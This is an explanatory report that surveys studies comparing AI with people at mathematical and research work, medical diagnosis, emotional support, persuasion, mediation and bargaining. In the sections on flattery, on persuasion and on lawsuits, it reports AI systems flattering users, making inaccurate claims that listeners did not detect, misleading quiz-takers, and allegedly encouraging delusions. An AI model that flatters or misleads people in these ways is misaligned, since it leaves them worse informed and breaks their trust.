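For now, AI does much of the technical work while people choose what to work on. Abhishek Saha, a mathematics professor in London, wrote on X that AI was at least as good in his field as a solid, tireless PhD student, and that he felt more like the conductor than the whole orchestra. Less experienced people can now direct this kind of work too. The Random Archivist describes a sixteen-year-old who used GPT-6.2 Astra to build a catalogue of 168 results on open conjectures, some of them partial. Lean has confirmed the stated results in 87 entries.

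Mathematicians also supply the questions. They often form new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so if AI takes over that work, good new questions may have to come from somewhere else. A count like djbinder's can't show whether AI is good at posing questions, because it starts with questions people have already asked.

### Diagnosis from a written record

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, but researchers can score new diagnoses against the ones recorded for past cases. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft used such cases to compare its system MAI-DxO with generalist doctors. The system has a language model act as several doctors who suggest diagnoses, ask questions and order tests. It starts with a short description of the patient's complaint and has to request any other information. The table gives the results from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New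 Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors could look things up, but each worked alone. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and Microsoft didn't test either group, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The study therefore shows AI beating a typical generalist by a wide margin, but not whether it beats the best diagnosticians.

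Most of the advantage came from the language model itself. GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases correctly. Microsoft's team of simulated doctors added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case.

In the study, a separate AI answered the questions in place of patients. It used the written record and could make up an answer where the record had none. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the emergency cases came only from admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians checked 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unchecked records have a similar error rate, even a doctor who diagnosed every case correctly would be marked wrong on some.

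Microsoft's scores leave out several parts of a doctor's work, and they don't measure whether patients would recover. For example, if a woman with chest pain mentions only as she is leaving that she stopped taking her tablets last month, her doctor has to notice that this matters, examine her again, and discuss whether an operation is worth the risk. Later the doctor has to check that the treatment is working. In Microsoft's next study, at a Boston hospital, consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care. That will better test the conversation, but the doctors will still be responsible for the patients.

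### Choosing what to research

A researcher who picks a poor question can waste a year, even if the work goes well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Models have to identify the proposal that this researcher preferred.

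Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would score 77%. The gap may be larger than it looks, because with so few pairs, random guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 guessing models would have a fair chance of reaching 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests that some of its score came from skill.

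The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected because the difference seemed clear. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, according to Baig and colleagues. On most of the proposals, experts hardly agreed on what was good, so a model had little shared taste to match.

One weakness was that models preferred proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This weakness looks fixable, but general improvements in newer models haven't fixed it. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang's November rerun, found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. However, Mythos Preview beat people in Anthropic's comparisons of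 research decisions, so the result may depend on the kind of decision.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with human-written papers in four fields of computing. The models were fairly good at finding the directions researchers were pursuing, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers on their chance of success. Ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so most of them probably weren't opportunities that people had missed.

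Carrying out an open-ended project is harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had suggested some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They also spent less than half of their budget for AI models. Two results are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, is also no longer among the strongest.

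AI can beat experienced researchers when the goal is to improve a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is consistent with TASTE, because an agent that can test its ideas needs much less taste. Suppose only 5% of its ideas work. If it has to pick one at random without testing, it has a 5% chance of success, but if it can test 100, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Testing ideas against a score can therefore make up for poor judgement, provided that the agent can make many attempts and the score measures what people care about.

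### Where discovery has sped up

METR's August 2026 study, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Its researchers had agents collect records of discoveries and checked whether the pace had changed that year. They warn that the data probably still contains mistakes and that companies may be keeping some discoveries private.

The clearest change was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. People credited AI with finding at least 18 of those. However, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all reported flaws rose by 45%, according to figures that METR cites from the security company VulnCheck. Attacks can come months after a disclosure, which may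 explain the gap, but many of the extra flaws may also matter little.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Its data end before the Navier–Stokes result and everything that followed, so that caution is now out of date.

METR saw no clear acceleration in its third area, making algorithms more efficient. Since then, there has been a jump in one of its seven examples, how fast computers could in principle multiply large grids of numbers. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the standard measure, an exponent, by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large, and in November OpenAI determined its exact value. This was a proven theoretical result, but the October method isn't yet faster in practice. METR's practical examples, such as the chess program Stockfish,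 showed no such jump by August.

### Why checking matters, and when it isn't enough

AI benefits in two ways when answers are easy to check. Developers can reward correct answers immediately in training, and a model in use can make many attempts and discard the failures. A model judging research proposals gets neither advantage, because every rating takes an expert's time and experts disagree.

| Task | How people check the result | AI's position |
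|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A program checks each step | Ahead of the best people on many problems |
| Reducing a measurable fault in a small model | A test gives a score | Ahead of ideas from 28 experienced researchers |
| Diagnosing a written case | Comparison with the recorded diagnosis | Ahead of generalists; not tested against specialists |
| Speeding up heavily optimised software | A timed run | No clear lead |
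| Choosing between research proposals | Experts' opinions | Behind researchers |
| Open-ended AI research | Peer review | Rejected in both trials |

The software row doesn't fit the pattern. A timed run is about as simple and objective as a test can be, yet AI agents did worse than people in METR's NanoGPT experiment, probably because most of the easy improvements had already been made. METR also suggests that differences in spending may matter, since companies have put a lot of money into using AI to find security flaws. When results are easy to check, AI can search much faster than people, but that only helps if there is something left that it is able to find.

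Checks that depend on the physical world are the slowest. Physicists can use AI to produce theories, but they need experiments to choose between two that both fit the known facts. Likewise, if an AI proposed a thousand new treatments overnight, researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients got better or worse.

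## Can AI give better emotional support than people?

AI can write comforting messages that people rate above those from strangers, and even from trained crisis volunteers. It is much less clear that AI leaves people better off. Therapy chatbots seem to reduce symptoms of depression, but when researchers compared AI with human helpers, neither clearly reduced symptoms more. Most of those helpers were students, and researchers have hardly begun to test AI against the best human carers.

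Emotional support includes recognising what someone feels, finding the right words, making the person feel better and caring about them. Tests can measure how well AI recognises emotions, raters can judge its words, and trials can track people's symptoms. These methods can't show whether an AI cares about anyone, or whether support without feeling counts as care.

### Recognising what someone feels

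In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five written tests. One question describes a man whose unpleasant supervisor has left, and asks whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Another asks what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies.

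Those people were mostly students and online workers, so the result puts AI above the average person but not necessarily above a gifted counsellor. The correct answers came from experts or from psychological theory, so a high score means that a model can identify what psychologists would recommend. At least three of the tests are available online, so the models' training data may have included them. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests that 467 people found about as hard as the originals, which memorised answers alone wouldn't explain.

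A written test gives the reader everything they need in a few sentences, while a friend talking in person may have to notice that "I'm fine" came too quickly. Schlegel and colleagues didn't test the models on faces or voices, though they cite research in which software recognised emotions from video and sound about as accurately as people do.

### Words that sound compassionate

In 2023 Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' answers to medical questions on a public Reddit forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Health professionals who didn't know which was which preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 comparisons and found its answers more empathetic, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). But ChatGPT's answers were also longer, and doctors replying to strangers online may not have much time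 to show empathy.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with stronger human writers. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, and rated the replies for compassion from 1 to 5. The human replies came from the best five of ten writers in the first two experiments, and from five Toronto crisis line volunteers in the other two.

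In the first experiment, raters didn't know who had written what, and they gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 and the selected writers 3.50. The average gap was 0.73 times the standard deviation of the gap across raters (effect size d = 0.73), so if the gaps follow a bell curve, about 77% of raters scored the AI higher. The table shows the next two experiments, in which only half the raters knew the source.

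| Human writers | AI's lead, source hidden | AI's lead, source shown | AI preferred, source hidden | AI preferred, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | 0.65 points | 0.27 points | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 points | 0.38 points | 74% | 62% |

Raters found the crisis volunteers no more compassionate than the selected laypeople, which suggests that a single written reply is a poor test of the volunteers' skills. They train for telephone calls, in which they can hear distress in a caller's voice, ask questions and stay on the line. In the experiment, they wrote one message to someone who would not reply.

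The raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles. An outside reader may reward a reply for covering every point, while someone whose father died this morning may want only one sentence. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked the recipients. Participants described a difficult situation they were facing, and AI's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did.

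Wenger and colleagues found a smaller advantage for AI. They had 148 people describe six situations from their own lives and choose a human or an AI to respond to each. The participants later received replies to up to two of these, one from each source they had chosen. They rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because each person's two replies were about different situations, and people may have given the AI the ones that suited it.

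AI's lead also depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. In an earlier experiment by Wenger and colleagues with imagined situations, AI beat undergraduate research assistants by 0.83 points for empathy. When they compared AI with the selected laypeople and crisis volunteers from the Toronto study, the lead fell to 0.18. The situations had changed too, so the better writers may not explain the whole drop. But AI had no reliable lead over these writers in how authentic its replies felt or how connected people felt to the responder. If moderately good writers can nearly match AI, the best writers might do better than it.

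*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between observers and recipients in live conversation. In the study, 227 people had an unscripted text-based or similar session with a licensed therapist, an ordinary language model, or a model with extra clinical software from the company Limbic. Clinicians who read the transcripts without knowing the source rated Limbic's version higher than the therapists. Limbic ran the study and has an interest in the result, yet the people who had the sessions rated its version and the therapists about equally.

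### What the AI label changes

The AI label effect is the change in how people value the same words once they learn that an AI wrote them. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues measured it in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) by showing people AI-written messages and telling some participants that a person wrote them. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 people, participants found the messages more empathetic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them, according to a Hebrew University summary (2025). The effect came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that a human writer had used AI.

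The effect of an AI label is usually modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled as human as more empathetic than advice labeled as AI (d = 0.27). The average rating under the human label was higher than about 61% of the ratings under the AI label. Advice credited to a human and an AI together was rated no better than advice credited to AI alone. The labels also affected how reliable people found the advice, but not how easy it was to understand.

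Knowing whether a reply came from a person or an AI has a modest effect, but it can still cancel out AI's lead, which is also modest. In the experiment with crisis volunteers, showing the source cut AI's lead by more than half. In the study by Yin and colleagues, human and AI replies did about equally well when they were labeled accurately.

People also mildly prefer a human when they can choose. In four experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose human replies 57–62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones. About a quarter of those who described their own problems chose AI most of the time.

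One argument for human empathy is that it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this, since people felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, especially if it came from a human. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the people. They may have judged effort by length and detail, which take an AI almost no effort to produce.

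The studies used different messages, models and questions, so comparing them by date can't show whether the label effect is shrinking, though experience with AI may reduce people's aversion to it. In some situations the AI label already helps. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments with 3,341 people on minor upsets such as rude remarks. People who received support from AI, or believed they had, worried less about being judged, and this improved how they felt. They also expected little empathy from AI, so its replies were more likely to exceed their expectations. That advantage may fade as people come to expect more.

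### Do people feel better afterwards?

A kind message may comfort someone for an evening without changing how they feel a month later. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, the first therapy chatbot based on generative AI to be tested in a clinical trial. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements among 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. The treatment lasted four weeks, and participants could keep using Therabot for four more. After eight weeks, symptoms among the participants with depression had fallen by about half on average. Participants said they could trust Therabot about as much as a human therapist.

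But the trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist. According to The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, the other 104 participants were on a waiting list. The trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, which is useful to know when therapists are scarce, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can match a therapist.

Results across chatbots are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten trials on depression and reports a d of −0.40, meaning the average chatbot user ended up with milder symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group. Across eight trials on anxiety, d was −0.03, practically no effect. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT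 or no support, and found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety.

The most informative comparison with human helpers is a Swedish trial from October 2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). It tested a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face feared situations, on adults with social anxiety. Some participants received weekly written feedback from a person and others from an AI. In each of these groups, the researchers told half the participants the true source of their feedback and misled the rest. A third group took the course without feedback, and a fourth was put on a waiting list.

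Participants rated their social anxiety on a scale from 0 to 68 and started at about 40.

| Group | Average score at the end | People who gave a final score |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 28.2 | 48 of 88 |
| Human feedback | 24.2 | 48 of 88 |
| Course without feedback | 24.4 | 20 of 44 |
| Waiting list | 40.0 | 37 of 43 |

Human feedback did four points better than AI feedback in the raw scores, but many people dropped out. When Hlynsson and colleagues used everyone's weekly scores, the gap shrank to 1.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points in AI's favour to 5.91 in the humans' favour. They had decided in advance to count AI as "no worse" only if they could rule out a human advantage of more than 3.32 points, and they couldn't.

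People who got no feedback improved as much as those who did, so the course itself may have caused most of the improvement. If so, the trial is weak evidence about whether AI or humans give better feedback. Ten of the 13 human therapists were students in their final term. A psychologist read every AI message before it was sent but never changed one.

The AI label made no detectable difference to symptoms either. Before the trial, 74% of people found treatment with human feedback more credible, so the label may affect people's expectations more than their symptoms. But the deception only partly worked. At the end, people promised a human averaged only 46.5, and those promised an AI 26.5, on a scale where 100 meant certainty that the feedback was human.

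In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) told everyone in treatment that their therapist was an AI, but trained psychology and psychiatry students secretly counselled half of them. After four weeks, neither group of 30 was clearly less anxious than a third group of 30 who received no treatment. The people counselled by the AI felt they had benefited less than those counselled by the students. Bias against AI therapists can't explain this difference, because both groups expected an AI. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

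### Company, loneliness and dependence

Many people turn to AI for company rather than treatment. Raveendhran and Foulk cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did, and users underestimated how much the apps would help. We can't infer from relief after a conversation what happens when someone talks to a chatbot every day and perhaps sees friends less.

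OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week randomised study of chatbot use with nearly 1,000 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

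The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025) argues that the analysis has important limitations and that the findings don't establish harm.

Dependence on a chatbot can also involve feeling responsible for it. The OpenAI and MIT study cites research in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, came to believe it had needs and feelings they had to look after. Friendships between people also involve obligations, but these users took on the burden of caring for a product.

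How much people use a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it helps. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) found that people used Limbic's therapy app 2.4 times as much as digital workbooks, but the app was only as effective as the workbooks over six weeks.

### Flattery and harm

People may rate AI's replies highly in part because the replies agree with them. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can reward flattery, and some empathy scales reward it too. For example, in their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues counted agreeing with the person as part of "validation", one of three qualities that raters scored.

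Flattery probably doesn't fully explain these results. In that experiment, AI outscored the crisis volunteers by 0.30 points on validation but by 0.55 on caring, which included offering comfort and support. And emotional intelligence tests have fixed answers, so a model can't score well on them by agreeing with everyone.

But the situations in these experiments rarely call for disagreement. If someone's father has died, there is nothing to correct. It is much harder to help a man who has stopped speaking to his sister because he is sure she is secretly recording him. A good carer would take his fear seriously without agreeing that she is recording him, which might make him angry. A reply that simply agreed with him could get a higher rating from him and leave him worse off.

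A chatbot can also miss a danger that a person would notice. Quartz (2026) describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had just lost their job, then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. The chatbot answered correctly with a list of bridges but overlooked the possible suicide risk.

Lawsuits allege that such failures have caused serious harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight US state attorneys general followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the complaints allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

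These are allegations, and individual cases can't show how often chatbots cause such harm. The OpenAI and MIT study cites earlier work suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide. A fair assessment would count both the people chatbots harmed and those they helped through a crisis.

Clinical trials are poorly suited to finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial the size of Therabot's, with 106 users, would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such case. Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk, as Hlynsson and colleagues did by turning away anyone with a significant risk of suicide. Huang and colleagues monitored every chatbot conversation so that they could step in. Neither trial shows what happens when someone in crisis talks to an unsupervised chatbot.

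### A fair test against the best carers

To find out whether AI is better than the best human carers, researchers would first have to find those carers. They could look for therapists whose patients had improved most, allowing for how ill the patients were at the start. They would then need to test these therapists with new patients, because some of the top results would have been luck. The test should let therapists work in person or by voice, since typing would keep them from using some of their skills, and let the AI use advantages such as being available at any hour.

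The trial would also have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of showing that AI is no more than 0.3 standard deviations worse, when the two are in fact equal, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

The Swedish trial had 48 final scores for each source. Showing that AI is better by 0.2 standard deviations would take about 392 people in each group, and more if some therapists are much better than others.

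Studies of emotional support should measure more than symptoms. In MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a critic of the Therabot trial argues that people also want therapy to help them understand themselves, make different choices and improve their relationships. These changes can take months or years. Researchers would also need to ask whether people became dependent on their helper, and whether the helper challenged harmful beliefs even when that made the conversation less pleasant.

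The comparison should also include human carers who use AI. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which AI suggestions made conversations between volunteers and people seeking support 19.6% more empathetic. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports that such suggestions were most helpful to volunteers who had found empathy difficult. The best support may therefore come from a person using AI, unless the recipient finds out that AI helped and values the words less.

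Most people in distress don't go to a therapist, and Wenger and colleagues note that their experiments compared AI only with strangers. To compare AI with friends, researchers could randomly assign people to take their next serious problem to either their closest friend or an AI they had used for months. The friend would know the person's history and could bring dinner, but might be asleep, tired of the subject or part of the problem.

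## Can AI outperform people in social roles?

In text conversations, AI persuades strangers more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. AI tutors have matched human tutors on test scores, and small groups slightly preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of people trained for the task. There is much less evidence about managing. Most of these results come from single short exchanges, while teachers, managers and mediators often deal with the same people for months or years.

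### Passing as human in a short chat

In the three-party Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes per test. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, when the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

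GPT-4o, a baseline, won only 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so the test mainly measures how well a program plays a person and is a poor measure of its other abilities.

The result also depends on the set-up. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish, judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. They seem to have been guessing, though 36 games are too few to rule out some skill. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person.

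A model that passes a Turing test has shown that it can seem human to a stranger for a few minutes. The judge can't ask about last month's conversation or find out whether the model keeps its promises. A model could pass without being good at persuading, teaching or managing anyone.

### Changing people's minds

AI can be persuasive even when people realise it is an AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. About three in four of those who faced GPT-4 realised that it was an AI, yet it was at least as persuasive as the human debaters.

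Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance. It is unclear whether the personal data helped, because Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error and no longer found a significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it.

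The human debaters had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade others during a ten-question quiz, and paid the quiz takers for correct answers. The persuaders had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

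| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the humans both at helping people and at misleading them. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over the humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, but results varied with the model, topic and form of conversation.

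Newer models have since faced much stronger opponents, including expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The experiments measured how far a conversation moved people's agreement with a British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

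| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. AI still led by 4.1 points in the next round. The best individual persuader scored about 9.9 points, compared with AI's average of 13.9.

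The canvassing firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, so the researchers also compared its canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6 at fundraising for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

### More claims, and more false ones

AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People found the slower AI more humanlike but less persuasive.

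This is an advantage in text, where nobody has to slow an AI down. It might not carry over to spoken conversation, which the experiments didn't include. At a normal 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in 95 seconds, and an AI that talked much faster would be hard to follow.

Writing faster lets AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models with 76,977 people across 707 political issues. It found that a prompt telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

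But the most persuasive models and prompts were also less accurate. With the prompt that emphasised facts, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The study estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim. The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

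Making false claims is a serious weakness in any role where people rely on what they hear. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false. A persuader can therefore score well on persuasion while leaving the listener worse informed.

AI's persuasiveness has also not grown exponentially with computing power. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, persuasiveness would rise by about one point a year. Differences in later training mattered more. For example, two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart.

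Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of it remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

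### Helping people agree

A mediator has to find something that people on opposing sides can accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, does this in six steps:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
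4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the group votes again.

The vote-counting method helps compromises win. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to lower it only for local elections. If the other four rank the local option second, that option beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though it was only one person's first choice.

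*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. The researchers randomly chose one member of each group as the human mediator, trained them, and promised them a generous bonus for each winning statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view.

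This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the human mediators had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The comparison also covers only one part of a mediator's job. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) does not include running the discussion in the AI's task. It describes speed and scale as the AI's main promise, since the AI writes in seconds what takes people several minutes.

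Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after simply exchanging opinions. Agreement isn't always the right goal, though. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A group may need to understand a disagreement properly before anyone tries to settle it.

A mediator in a live quarrel also has to deal with anger. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played a seller arguing with a buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. GPT-4o always played the buyer. The mediator was GPT-5 or another online participant, and some disputes had no mediator.

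The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and it suggested more trade-offs. For example, a seller who cares mostly about a bad review might give a refund if the buyer removes it. There was only marginal evidence that the AI produced better deals for the two sides combined. Again, the human mediators were novices, and the sellers were role-playing, with at most $3 at stake.

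### Bargaining under an AI label

Even a very skilled AI negotiator might get worse deals because of how people treat it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round, 72.5 pence compared with 87.9.

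Players labeled as AI earned less, mostly because they got smaller shares when included in deals, and partly because other players left them out slightly more often. Describing the AI as acting for a human made no clear difference, so someone who sends an AI to negotiate might also earn less. To make up for this, the AI would have to earn about 21% more than a person would under the same label.

The experiment isolates the effect of the AI label and doesn't test how well AI bargains. Real AI negotiators might behave differently, and people might respond to them differently. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people negotiate with AI the way they do with one another.

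### Tutoring and lasting learning

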